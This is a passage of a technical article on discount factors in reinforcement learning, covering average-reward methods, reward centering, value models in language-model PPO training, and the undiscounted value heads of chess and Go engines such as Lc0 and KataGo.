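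The proposed remedy is to learn the logarithm of the value. The gap is then 2 ln(1/γ), or 0.21 at γ = 0.9, at every point in the corridor. Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so the method learns separate values for positive and negative rewards. It also averages random outcomes on the ordinary scale before taking logarithms, since averaging the logarithms would give the wrong value.

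A high discount factor can also be a training aid, which complicates the regulariser view. In the corridor, a designer might raise γ from 0.9 to 0.99 because the network can't represent the smaller gaps, rather than because the score requires a longer horizon.

### Discounts that change during training

If the best discount rises as data accumulate, the designer can raise γ during training. A simple schedule multiplies 1 − γ by 0.98 after each round, so the effective horizon grows by about 2% a round, from 20 steps at γ = 0.95 to 100 steps after 80 rounds. The critic first learns the short-range values, which converge quickly, and then extends them. In DQN, a gradual increase can greatly reduce the number of training steps. However, an agent that starts with a short horizon may settle on quick rewards and stop exploring before the horizon is long enough for better strategies to look worthwhile.

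OpenAI Five's training used a schedule of this kind, raising the discount from 0.998 to 0.9997. For a given average reward, this increase made the constant part of an unscaled critic's output almost seven times as large. A critic saved soon after such an increase may still be adjusting, in which case its values are not correct for either discount.

The training algorithm can also adjust the discount. Amit and colleagues mention that Xu, van Hasselt and Silver achieved significant gains this way in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The algorithm in that paper updates the agent with the current γ, measures on new data how a small change in γ would have affected the result, and moves γ in the direction that improves it. Because γ keeps changing, the network also receives it as an input. The measurement needs its own fixed discount, which serves as an evaluation discount. The adjustable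 γ is then only a tool for improving the fixed objective, as the regulariser view describes.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, examine how the trade-off between bias and estimation error depends on the structure of the task. They find support for shorter horizons, especially when the agent sees only part of the state and so has to use one estimate for situations it can't tell apart.

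Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, applied a related idea to language models that solve maths problems. They left the rewards undiscounted and instead reduced the training weight of later tokens, with a larger reduction after passages where the model was uncertain about its next token. One version did this for every answer, and another only for answers that scored below the average for the same question. They compared both with ordinary GRPO on 500 problems:

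| Model | Ordinary GRPO (%) | All answers discounted (%) | Below-average answers discounted (%) | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.6 | 84.8 | 84.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.0 | 65.0 | 68.6 | about 4 |

All the differences are within the margin of error. The larger model scored 84.6% before this training, although the researchers subtract 1.5 points from that baseline to allow for differences in prompt format. They report that discounting only the below-average answers made rewards vary much less during training on the 3B model but nearly doubled the variation on the 1.5B model. The reported variation for ordinary GRPO is identical for the two models to four decimal places, which is unlikely for separate training runs. The experiment offers little support for the regulariser view, and GRPO has no critic in any case.

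### Reading a short horizon

A critic's short horizon may reflect scarce data or a limited network rather than a preference for early reward. One designer could train a critic at γ = 0.9 because early rewards matter more, and another could train one at γ = 0.99 with a penalty of 0.05 on squared values, rescaling the rewards and the learning rate to match. By the penalty result, the two critics would be identical if they had the same data and starting weights, so no one could tell from the network alone which designer had trained it.

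The shorter horizon also lowers some values more than others. Rathnam and colleagues show that the shortfall is a weighted sum of the values of the states ahead, with the most weight on the nearest ones. It is therefore largest when the agent is about to reach high-value states. A low estimate at that point may reflect the training discount more than a lack of future reward.

The agent may act impatiently whatever the designer's reason for discounting, because it chooses actions using these values. Training records can help identify the reason, especially if they show that the designer compared several discounts on an undiscounted score. If scarce data were the reason for the low γ, repeating that comparison with much more data should raise the best-scoring γ, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. A designer who then kept γ at 0.9, despite a better score at 0.99, would probably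 have another reason for the short horizon, such as a real preference for early reward.

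## The view that the discount should be removed

If a low discount is only a training aid, it does not belong in the definition of a good policy. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue that in any task that never ends, policies should be judged by average reward, without a discount.

One argument for removing the discount starts from the usual definition of the best discounted policy, which must have the highest value in every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can choose its action separately in each state. A neural network usually can't represent every policy, and there may be no best one among those it can represent.

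Suppose a robot moves back and forth between rooms X and Y, one move per step. Its network can't distinguish the rooms, so the robot has to press the same button in both. Button 1 gives 1 point in X only, and button 2 gives 1.1 points in Y only.

| Discount | Button | Value in X | Value in Y | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 2.78 | 2.22 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2.44 | 3.06 | 2.75 |
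| 0.95 | 1 | 10.26 | 9.74 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 10.72 | 11.28 | 11 |

At γ = 0.8, button 1 is better in X and button 2 is better in Y, so neither button is better overall under the definition. Pressing a button at random only gives values in between. The designer needs a rule for combining the two rooms' values into one score. The robot spends half its time in each room, so the plain average is a natural choice. Button 2 has the higher average at both discounts.

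### Why γ cannot change this ranking

The same holds in general. Let d list the share of time that a policy spends in each state in the long run. Moving one step ahead leaves these shares unchanged, so dP = d. Multiplying V = r + γPV by d gives

dV = dr + γdPV = r̄ + γdV, so dV = r̄/(1−γ)

The average value is therefore the average reward times 1/(1−γ), which is the same for every policy. Changing γ rescales all the scores without changing their order. In the example, the average rewards are 0.5 and 0.55 points per step. Naik and colleagues note that the result also holds for other fixed discount weights with a finite sum. The result fails for hyperbolic discounting, whose weights have an infinite sum.

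An ordinary discounted agent doesn't necessarily maximise average reward. Q-learning picks the action with the highest value in the current state, which is not the same as maximising the average value over all the states the policy will visit. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between 1 point now and 2 points n steps later, and both routes take equally long to return to the choice. Waiting doubles the average reward, but the agent waits only if 2γⁿ is greater than 1, so the half-life of its discount must be longer than n. For a delay of 50 steps, γ must be above 0.986, and for 500 steps above 0.9986, so no fixed γ below 1 is high enough for every task. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar task with two loops, where the agent picks the worse loop at any γ below about 0.80.

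### Objectives tied to a start state

The ranking argument depends on weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. A designer can instead score policies by their discounted value at a fixed starting state, and that ranking does depend on γ. If the robot starts in X, button 1 is better when γ is below 1/1.1 (about 0.91), and button 2 is better above that. This objective gives every policy a single score, so it also works for a network that can't represent every policy.

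Naik and colleagues reject discounting for continuing tasks because it gives too much weight to the early part of the agent's life, and the agent may never return to its starting state. This objection is strong for a system that cools a data centre for years. It is weaker for an investor who needs the money soon or a machine that may break down, because early rewards matter more in those cases. The algebra shows that γ has no effect on one particular objective, but the designer still has to decide whether that objective is the right one.

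Average reward has the opposite weakness. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that it leaves out any reward the agent collects in a finite period. A policy that loses 1,000 points before settling into a good routine has the same average reward as one that starts the routine at once.

Average reward can also jump when the policy changes slightly, which makes gradient methods less effective. Suppose an agent is in a room that gives no reward, and at each step it leaves with probability ε for a room that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Its average reward is 0 if ε is 0 and 1 if ε is anything above 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the value of the first room rises more gradually, from 0 at ε = 0 to about 9 at ε = 0.001 and about 50 at ε = 0.01. Discounting therefore gives the agent a reason to leave sooner, whereas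 its average reward is the same whenever it leaves, as long as it eventually does.

### What an average-reward critic outputs

An average-reward critic learns without γ. After each step, the algorithm updates it with

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r − R̄ + V(s′) − V(s))

where α is the learning rate and R̄ is a running estimate of the average reward. Subtracting R̄ prevents the values from growing without limit. Naik and colleagues trace the first learning algorithm of this kind to 1993, and they cite a version of Q-learning from 2001 with convergence guarantees.

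The critic learns differential values, which are 1, −1 and 0 in the three-state loop that gives 3 points per lap. The update depends only on the difference between V(s′) and V(s), so adding 10 to every estimate doesn't affect it, and a critic that outputs 11, 9 and 10 is just as correct. The gap of 2 between A and B means that an agent starting from A is, on average, 2 points ahead of one starting from B. A single output has no such meaning by itself, and a negative one doesn't mean that the agent will lose points. Finding how much reward the agent collects per step requires R̄.

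### Reward centering

Naik and colleagues, in *Reward Centering*, also take average reward as the goal, but they keep γ as a setting of the algorithm. They subtract R̄ from each reward and then learn discounted values as usual:

δ = r − R̄ + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ

Here η sets how fast R̄ changes relative to the values. If rewards stay above R̄, the errors δ tend to be positive and R̄ rises. This removes most of the constant offset, r̄/(1−γ), from the critic's output.

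A simpler version moves R̄ a small step towards each new reward. It works well when the agent learns about the policy it is following, but its estimate can be wrong when a different policy collects the data. The researchers tested this on a row of seven states. Stepping off the right end pays 7 points, stepping off the left end pays 1, and either move returns the agent to the middle. A policy that goes left or right with equal probability earns 0.25 points per step. When the data came from a policy that went right 70% of the time, the simple estimate settled around 0.5. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.25 in R̄ shifts every value by 25 points. The version based on δ, which weights each update by how likely the evaluated policy was to take the same action, stayed much closer to 0.25.

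The values are usable even if R̄ is inexact. Once the critic has converged, its output is the ordinary discounted value minus R̄/(1−γ), whatever R̄ is. Wan and colleagues give a formula for what the estimates converge to when the critic is a table. For the three-state loop at γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, R̄ converges to 0.968 instead of 1, and the outputs for A, B and C are 4.2, 2.2 and 3.2. Adding 96.8 to each gives the ordinary discounted values of 101, 99 and 100. Without R̄, only the differences between states can be recovered from the critic.

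On Naik and colleagues' queuing task, Q-learning with centering matched or beat the ordinary version at every discount tested, and for many settings of η it kept improving as γ increased to 1. Adding −8, −4, 4 or 8 to every reward strongly affected how well the ordinary version learned, but made little difference with centering. The researchers saw similar patterns in three other small tasks: moving a puck to changing targets, balancing a pendulum and catching falling fruit.

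### Centering in larger tasks

Wan and colleagues also tested centering with the same four algorithms on their 15 simulated robot tasks. They measured the average reward over a million steps of training, relative to random actions. The medians below come from their results for individual tasks.

| Algorithm | Mean improvement (%) | Median improvement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51.2 | 10.2 |
| TD3 | 21.9 | 10.7 |
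| SAC | 158.1 | 3.1 |
| PPO | 8.5 | 3.8 |

The typical gain is much smaller than the mean gains. Centering improved SAC by 2,273% on Swimmer, where the ordinary version had barely learned anything, but by only 7% on average across the other 14 tasks. The comparison also slightly favours centering, because the researchers reported the best setting for each method and the centred versions had more settings to choose from. On six Atari games, centering improved DQN by 10.8% on average.

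Centering removed the harm from adding 100 to every reward. Raising γ towards 1 still lowered performance in many tasks, though much less than without centering. On the smaller tasks, a high γ had done no lasting damage. A large offset therefore explains only part of the harm from a high γ, and designers of larger agents may still need to tune γ. This fits the regulariser view better than the view that γ can be removed.

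### The Blackwell discount factor

A designer can also try to get the undiscounted answer from a discounted method by setting γ high enough. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest threshold above which every policy optimal for γ is also Blackwell optimal, meaning that it stays optimal as γ approaches 1. A Blackwell optimal policy also has the highest possible average reward.

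In their example, an agent chooses once among three actions. The first pays 1 point immediately. The second pays 0, then 6, then −8, and the third pays 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. The values are

1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ²

The second action is best when γ is between 0.25 and 0.5. From 0.5 upwards the first action is optimal, but at exactly 0.75 the third action ties with it. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 0.75, not 0.5. An agent trained at 0.75 could settle on the third action and get an undiscounted total of 0.89 points instead of 1.

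Trying a few discounts isn't enough to tell whether γ is above the threshold. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the ranking of two policies can reverse any number of times as γ rises, at any chosen discounts. An agent that learns the same policy at 0.9 and 0.99 may learn a different one at 0.999.

They also derive a formula for a discount that is always high enough if the environment has finitely many states and actions and its rewards and probabilities are fractions. The formula is very conservative. For an environment with two states, deterministic moves and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, it gives an effective horizon of about 26 million steps. Linear programming can still solve such a problem in a reasonable time if the environment is fully known, but TD learning can't, because the number of updates it needs grows with the horizon.

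Later work has tightened the bounds, but some environments do need a very long horizon. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, cite examples with n states and random moves where the required horizon grows like 2^(n/3), doubling with every three states added. Maximising average reward alone can require a much shorter horizon. They cite an earlier result that 8Wn³ steps are enough for this in deterministic games with whole-number rewards of at most W in size. With 10 states and W = 1, that is 8,000 steps, or a γ of 0.999875.

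These guarantees apply to policies that are exactly optimal for γ, so they don't cover a policy based on a critic with errors. Naik and colleagues point out that the threshold also depends on dynamics the agent doesn't know.

### Tasks that always end

If every run ends, the total reward is finite and the designer can set γ to 1. The critic then predicts the total reward still to come. When the only reward is a final result, the critic predicts that result, as in chess and Go engines.

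Discounting can stop an agent from reaching its goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six positions in a row and a goal at one end. From the other end, the five moves to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while staying put costs 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.9, staying put has a discounted cost of 10 and reaching the goal has one of 11.4, so the best policy is to stay put. The best policy reaches the goal only when γ is above about 0.92. The paper's alternative is an explicit action that ends the run at the goal, after which costs stop. Without discounting, reaching the goal then costs 15, while never reaching it costs an infinite amount.

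γ = 1 is less safe if some policies never finish. Suppose a state leads back to itself with no reward. Its TD target at γ = 1 is its own current estimate, so a wrong estimate of 50 stays at 50. At γ = 0.99, the target would be 49.5, and repeated updates would bring the estimate down to the correct value of 0.

The designer can also choose whether a task ends. In one of Wan and colleagues' experiments, a simulated humanoid robot had to run as fast as possible, and the simulator put it back on its feet whenever it was about to fall. For one group of agents, each fall ended the training run, while the other group lost 10 points per fall but kept collecting rewards afterwards. The researchers then tested both groups for 10,000 steps in the continuing version. With SAC, the agents trained on separate runs fell 1.4 times on average and earned 6.16 points per step, while those trained on the continuing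 task fell 163.5 times and earned 8.01. Treating a fall as an ending amounts to setting γ to 0 at that point, so it made falling look worse than it was in the task used for testing.

### Value models in language-model training

A language model's answer always ends, either with an end marker or at a token limit. Ayoub and colleagues note that if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the undiscounted return equals the probability of success. A critic (usually called a value model) trained on this reward with γ = 1 therefore estimates at each token how likely the finished answer is to be right.

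A critic trained without a discount does not assign higher values to answers because they are short. Suppose two unfinished answers each have a 70% chance of being right, and one needs 100 more tokens while the other needs 2,000. Both have a value of 0.7 at γ = 1, but at γ = 0.999 the values are 0.63 and 0.09, and the second answer could easily be mistaken for one that is almost certainly wrong.

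PPO has another setting, λ, that is easy to confuse with γ. It controls how far the training target relies on observed rewards rather than the critic's own later estimates. At λ = 0, the target is the ordinary TD target, and at λ = 1 it is the full observed return. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a final score 200 tokens away has a direct weight of less than 0.0001 in the target, and almost all the rest of the target comes from the critic's estimates. λ doesn't discount the value itself, because the target is still correct on average when those estimates are accurate, but any bias in them can last a long time.

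*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) addresses this problem in models that write long chains of reasoning. Designers often initialise the value model from a reward model, which was trained for a different objective. According to the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), the resulting bias favours shorter outputs, so the policy stops producing long reasoning. A badly initialised value model can therefore lead to short answers even without a discount.

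The proposed method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), first trains the value model on answers from a fixed policy. It then uses λ = 1 for the critic and λ = 0.95 for the policy. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary PPO did not improve on the starting model, while VC-PPO did much better than GRPO. Using the same λ for the critic and the policy lowered all four reported scores, in one case from 41.9 to 29.4. *VAPO* (2025), a later method, uses both changes.

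Setting λ to 1 doesn't determine γ. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the critic's targets at λ = 1 as Monte Carlo returns, which are sums of observed rewards, but those sums would still be discounted if γ were 0.999. A reader therefore has to check γ in the training configuration before interpreting a value model's output as a probability of success.

Even without a discount, the reward can favor short answers. The same survey reports that VAPO subtracts a penalty at each token for moving away from a reference model, while VC-PPO does not. With the penalty, the critic predicts the final score minus all remaining penalties. At γ = 1, an answer with a 70% chance of success and 0.05 points of expected penalties therefore has a value of 0.65. Longer answers can collect more penalties, which lowers their value.

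## Game engines with undiscounted value heads

The value heads of chess and Go engines are the best-known critics with γ = 1. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source chess engine based on AlphaZero, learns from games played on volunteers' computers. All three use one network with two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each legal move, and the value head predicts the result of the game.

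The training target for the value head is the final result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Each position in a game has the same target, with the sign reversed when the other player is to move. If White wins after 60 moves, the target is 1 before White's first move and still 1 before the last. Training reduces (z − v)², so the output v moves towards the average result:

v = P(win) − P(loss)

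If similar positions lead to a win in 60% of games, a draw in 30% and a loss in 10%, the best output is 0.5 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). Some descriptions use a scale from 0 to 1 instead. *Value calculations for win/draw/loss* (Kirkpatrick, 2018) counts a draw as 0.5, so the same position would have a value of 0.75.

According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, developers have also experimented with using the average value from a search, instead of the game result, as the training target. This target has no discount either, because the search averages predicted results regardless of how many moves away they are.

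MuZero discounts future rewards on Atari but not in board games, so only its Atari values have a built-in time preference. In board games it uses γ = 1 and learns from the final result. On Atari, where points arrive throughout a long game, it uses γ = 0.997 and learns from the next few rewards plus a discounted estimate of the rest (with the square-root transform described earlier).

### A mate in 3 and a mate in 40

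Without a discount, a guaranteed mate in 3 and a guaranteed mate in 40 both have a value of 1. If the target were multiplied by γ = 0.99 for each of the winner's moves, including the last, their values would be 0.97 and 0.67. If both players' moves counted, the values would be 0.95 and 0.45.

A discount of this size would also make an engine take bad risks. A 70% chance of mate in 3, with a draw otherwise, would be worth 0.68, slightly more than the certain mate in 40. With a discount much closer to 1, the engine would rank winning above speed, as in the shortest-path result for pass/fail tasks. But at γ = 0.9999 the values of the two mates would differ by only 0.004, and the value head's error could easily exceed that.

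For the losing side, the discounted values are −0.97 for the faster loss and −0.67 for the slower one, so delaying even a certain defeat gives the engine a higher value. Without a discount, both are −1, and delay helps only if it could change the result. If a longer defence gives the opponent a 5% chance of making a mistake that allows a draw, it is worth −0.95, and the engine should still choose it.

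The winning margin doesn't affect the value either. Suppose a Go engine can play a sharp move that wins by 20 points in 90% of games, or a quiet move that wins by half a point in 99%. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the values are 0.8 and 0.98, so the engine plays the quiet move. AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero's predecessor, became known for giving up points this way when ahead. It won its first game against Ke Jie in 2017 by half a point, although the narrow margin alone doesn't show how many points it gave away.

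### How the search breaks ties

These engines don't simply play the move with the highest value-head output. They use the network to guide a search through possible continuations, and each visit to a move adds one more evaluation to its average, Q. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* gives the rule for choosing which move to visit next. It is the one with the highest Q + U, where

U = c × P × √N_total / (1 + N)

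P is the policy head's probability for the move, N is the move's visit count so far, N_total is the position's visit count, and c is a constant. After the search, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

If two moves have the same Q, the policy determines how the search divides its visits. Suppose one move leads to mate in 3 and another to mate in 40. Both have a Q of 1, but P is 0.15 for the quick mate and 0.45 for the slow one. After 400 visits, the quick mate has about 100 and the slow one about 300, so the engine plays the slow one. Further training doesn't necessarily correct this. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) describes Lc0's policy as trained to reproduce the results of search, and that search doesn't favor faster mates.

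In practice, values are rarely exactly equal. With Lc0's default c of 1.75, U is only about 0.05 for both moves at the end of this search, so an error of a few hundredths in Q can also affect the choice. During self-play, AlphaZero adds random noise to the policy's probabilities and sometimes plays moves other than the most visited. It turns both off in matches, but searching on several processor threads can still introduce randomness.

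The search can also favour a quick mate without a discount. If it reaches checkmate, it uses the exact result instead of the value head's estimate. Lc0's "sticky endgames" setting, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, then carries that result back to the previous position. A mate the search can reach therefore has a value of 1, while a longer win may have an estimated value of 0.97. Indifference to speed matters most when every mate is too far away for the search to find.

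### The fifty-move rule and aimless play

In chess, a player can claim a draw after each side has made 50 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. Ten aimless moves at the start of this count don't change the likely result. But if the count stands at 45 and mate needs ten more moves without a capture or a pawn move, the opponent can claim a draw first. An accurate value head would lower its output as the limit approached and a draw became more likely, but not earlier.

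Lc0 drew two games against grandmaster Andrew Tang under this rule, on moves 164 and 170, according to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*. A long draw is a sign of wasted play only if the engine had a winning position. Better evidence that Lc0 converted wins slowly is that its developers wanted in 2020 to reduce its "shuffling", or moving pieces back and forth without making progress. Brian Richardson (2021), in the forum thread *Lc0 Game Length*, also described Lc0 as known for "trolling" in endgames.

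### Lc0 against perfect endgame tables

Endgame tables contain the result of perfect play for every position with few pieces, so researchers can check an engine's moves exactly. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Lc0 version 0.27 on three- and four-piece endgames, using only positions where the choice of move could change the result. They tested a weak network from early in training and a strong one, each with and without a search of 400 simulations.

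| Endgame | Positions | Mistakes, weak network alone (%) | Mistakes, strong network alone (%) | Mistakes, strong network with search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against bare king | 8,596 | 4.5 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 8.5 | 0.15 | 0.0018 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 8.9 | 0.25 | 0.0029 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 7.3 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 10.0 | 0.44 | 0.0089 |
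| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 10.4 | 0.14 | 0.0003 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 11.7 | 0.24 | 0.0036 |

The strong network with search also made no mistakes with a queen or a rook against a bare king. Across all nine endgames, it made 714 mistakes in 20.7 million positions, or about one in 29,000.

These error rates don't measure how quickly an engine wins. Haque and colleagues count a move as a mistake only if it turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a move that lengthens a win from mate in 3 to mate in 40 counts as correct. They also test each position separately, so an engine could shuffle between two winning positions, make no mistakes by this definition and still draw the game. They do not establish how often Lc0 would reach the fifty-move limit in this way.

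With perfect play, the correct value is 1 for a winning move and 0 for a drawing move, but the value head's estimates can be far off. In one position, a winning queen move had a value of only 0.35, while a drawing alternative had 0.007. The policy slightly preferred the drawing move, but the values were different enough for the search to find the win. Even a value of 0.91 does not guarantee a win. In another position, a king move that only draws had that value, higher than the 0.85 for a winning move, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to choose the win.

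### Separate win, draw and loss outputs

A single value can't distinguish a quiet position from a risky one. A position that leads to a win in 5% of games, a draw in 90% and a loss in 5% has a value of 0, and so does one that leads to a win in 45%, a draw in 10% and a loss in 45%.

Lc0 therefore replaced its single value with the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The engine gained support for them in February 2019, and all its networks since July 2019 have had them, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020). In an example given there, the probabilities are 39.5%, 32.4% and 28.1%. The search needs a single value, and the simplest way to get one is to subtract the loss probability from the win probability, which gives 0.114.

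Lc0's extra outputs distinguish two drawn games it played against Stockfish, another leading engine, in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). In one, Stockfish's evaluation was 0.0 from move 22 onwards, but Lc0 put the probability of a draw below 50% until about move 50. In the other, Lc0 rated a draw as very likely from early on.

Separate probabilities also let a user change the value of a draw without training a new network. In Armageddon chess, a draw counts as a win for Black, so for White the quiet position above is worth 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 and the risky one 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) reports that an early version of this adjustment had little effect on Lc0's choice of openings. Version 0.30 added a contempt setting, which adjusts the three probabilities for the difference in strength between the players.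 The probabilities still concern only the result, so a certain win in 40 moves gets the same value as a certain win in 3.

### The moves-left head

Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a moves-left head, a separate output that predicts how much longer the game will last. The developers hoped it would help the search find shorter wins, teach the network to shuffle less in training games and improve the engine's use of its clock.

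Lc0's moves-left head predicts how many half-moves (moves by one player) remain in the game. It learns from the games Lc0 actually plays, so its prediction differs from the distance to mate in an endgame table, which assumes that the winner mates as fast as possible and the loser resists for as long as possible. If Lc0's games take 60 half-moves to finish from positions where mate was possible in 5, the head will learn to predict about 60.

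During the search, Lc0 compares the predicted remaining game length after each move with the prediction for the current position. It multiplies the difference by a slope and limits the result to between −0.03 and 0.03. This gives a bonus to moves that shorten the game when Lc0 is winning or lengthen it when Lc0 is losing. The bonus applies only if the absolute value of Q, the search's value estimate, is above 0.8. Lc0 also scales the bonus by a factor that depends on Q and reaches 1 when the result is certain. The search chooses moves by Q + U + bonus, where U is the exploration term.

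The published list of defaults shows the slope as 0.00, probably because of rounding, since a slope of exactly zero would turn the bonus off. Leela Chess Zero's listed slope for the TCEC season 26 final is 0.0027. At that setting, if a win is certain, a move that shortens it by 10 half-moves earns 0.027, and one that shortens it by 12 or more earns the maximum of 0.03.

This is enough to change which move Lc0 plays in the earlier example. Suppose the moves-left head predicts 40 half-moves for the current position, 4 after the first move of the quick mate and 78 after the first move of the slow one. The quick mate gains 0.03 and the slow one loses 0.03. After 400 visits, the quick mate has about 214 and the slow one about 186, so Lc0 plays the quick mate even though its policy probability is a third of the slow one's.

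The limit on the bonus also prevents the bad risks that a discount of 0.99 would encourage. A bonus of 0.03 can offset a fall of at most 3 percentage points in the chance of winning if the alternative is a draw. The gap between the best and worst bonuses is 0.06, or 6 points.

Early settings were much stronger. Karlson Pfannschmidt (2020), in the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, suggested a limit of 0.9, a slope of 0.009 and a threshold of 0.3 for a small test network, and expected much less shuffling in won positions. Leela Chess Zero's *Recent Releases of lc0* shows that version 0.30 raised the default threshold from 0 to 0.8 and made the bonus increase gradually above it. The developers recommend 0.9 or 0.95 with extreme contempt settings.

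Leela Chess Zero's developers also improved the engine's predictions of game length. In *lc0 v0.26.0-rc1*, they reduced the number of visits to moves that lose immediately, because these visits could distort the predictions even though the engine would rarely play such moves.

Evidence of the moves-left head's effect on play is informal. Richardson wrote that it didn't appear to make Lc0 stronger but did tend to reduce trolling. Neither he nor Pfannschmidt gives game lengths or results with and without it. A small effect on strength would make sense because a win counts for one point however long it takes, so the head can improve the score only if delay would otherwise lead to a draw or a mistake.

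In other kinds of search, game length can help an engine judge moves. Pepels, Tak and colleagues got better results in six two-player games by adjusting the rewards from simulated games in two ways, one of which depends on how many moves the simulated game lasts. These searches used simulated games instead of a trained value head, so the gains don't carry over directly to Lc0.

Stockfish gives faster wins higher scores by subtraction rather than by multiplying the value of winning by a discount. When an endgame table confirms a win, Stockfish 16 shows a score of 200 minus the number of half-moves needed to reach it, so a win 5 half-moves away shows as 195 and one 79 half-moves away as 121.

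Work on Lc0 was continuing in 2026. *Lc0 Status Update* (Jung, 2026), which reposts a project update, reports that training had been disrupted since January, after a storage server went offline during a move. Attempts to train one of the main networks further through self-play had only brought it back to its previous strength. The developers were considering adding more heads. Stockfish 18's training process can also draw on more than 100 billion positions that Lc0 has evaluated.

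### KataGo's score utility

Go engines can use the final score as well as the result. KataGo, an open-source Go engine based on AlphaZero, predicts both, and its search can add a bonus for a larger margin:

utility = result + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The result is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, x is the final margin in points, and b is the width of the board. The reference margin x₀ is close to the score KataGo predicts at the start of the search, and c sets how much the margin matters. The arctangent flattens out at both ends, so no margin can add more than c.

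Suppose c is 0.5, the board is 19 points wide and KataGo predicts a win by 10. A win by half a point is worth 0.85, a win by 10 is worth 1, and a win by 20 is worth 1.15. These values discourage KataGo from giving up points when it is ahead, but they also encourage small risks. It would give up a certain win by 10 for a chance to win by 20, as long as the risk of losing by half a point instead was no more than about 7%. A smaller c would make it more cautious.

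KataGo's score utility doesn't reward speed, so two wins by 20 points have the same utility even if one takes 100 moves longer. Version 1.3 added a separate estimate of the current lead, in points, for players analysing a game.

### Reading a value near 1

An AlphaZero-style value of 0.9 means that the network predicts an average result close to a win, based on the games or searches it learned from. The value doesn't show whether the win will take 3 moves or 40, or whether the margin will be half a point or 30 points. It also doesn't show how urgent the next move is. If only one move keeps the win but the engine reliably finds it, the value can be as high as in a position where every move wins.

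Values often move towards 1 or −1 late in a game, because fewer chances remain for the result to change. But the value alone doesn't show how close the game is to its end, since a large advantage early in a game can have the same value as a small one near the end.

The way an engine displays its value can also be misleading. Chess programs traditionally show an advantage in pawns, and in 2020 Lc0 converted its value to hundredths of a pawn with

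90 × tan(1.5637541897 × Q)

A Q of 0.9 appears as an advantage of about 5.5 pawns, and a Q of 0.99 as nearly 40. The 34-pawn difference reflects an expected result only 0.09 higher, not extra material.

The network may still contain information about future moves that the value doesn't show. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) trained a simple probe on Lc0's internal activations to predict a player's next move after the opponent's reply. The probe was right 92% of the time in puzzles with a single best line of play. When they changed the activations on that future move's target square, the network often gave a much lower probability to the correct first move. They report that their findings also apply to the value output, which shares most of its network with the policy. They selected difficult puzzles that Lc0 solves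 correctly, so the results don't show that it looks ahead in every position or that it tracks the distance to mate.

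## The view that one discount is not enough

Lc0's moves-left head supplies information that a single value leaves out. A critic can also have several value outputs that predict the same reward at different discounts. One argument for this design is that a single γ may not match the risks the agent faces. Another is that learning several values at once may improve training, even if the agent acts on only one of them.

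The first argument starts from the interpretation of γ as a constant chance that the world continues after each step. A fixed γ suits an agent that knows this chance. But suppose half of all worlds end with probability 1% after each step and the other half with probability 20%, and the agent can't tell which kind it is in. A reward one step away then has an average weight of 0.895, which is 10.5% less than the weight of an immediate reward. Between steps 20 and 21 the weight falls by only 1.3%, because nearly all the worlds with a 20% chance of ending have already ended. A single γ can't produce both drops because it lowers the weight by the same percentage at every step.

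### Unknown risk and hyperbolic weights

In 1998, Peter Sozou derived the weights for a continuous range of possible risks, and Fedus and colleagues later applied his argument to reinforcement learning. The argument describes risk with a hazard rate, λ. A world with hazard λ survives t steps with probability e^(−λt), so the matching discount is γ = e^(−λ). When λ is small, it is close to the chance that the world ends at each step, so a hazard of 0.05 means a 4.9% chance.

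Suppose the agent believes that λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low hazards are the most likely. The density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k), and the average chance of surviving t steps is

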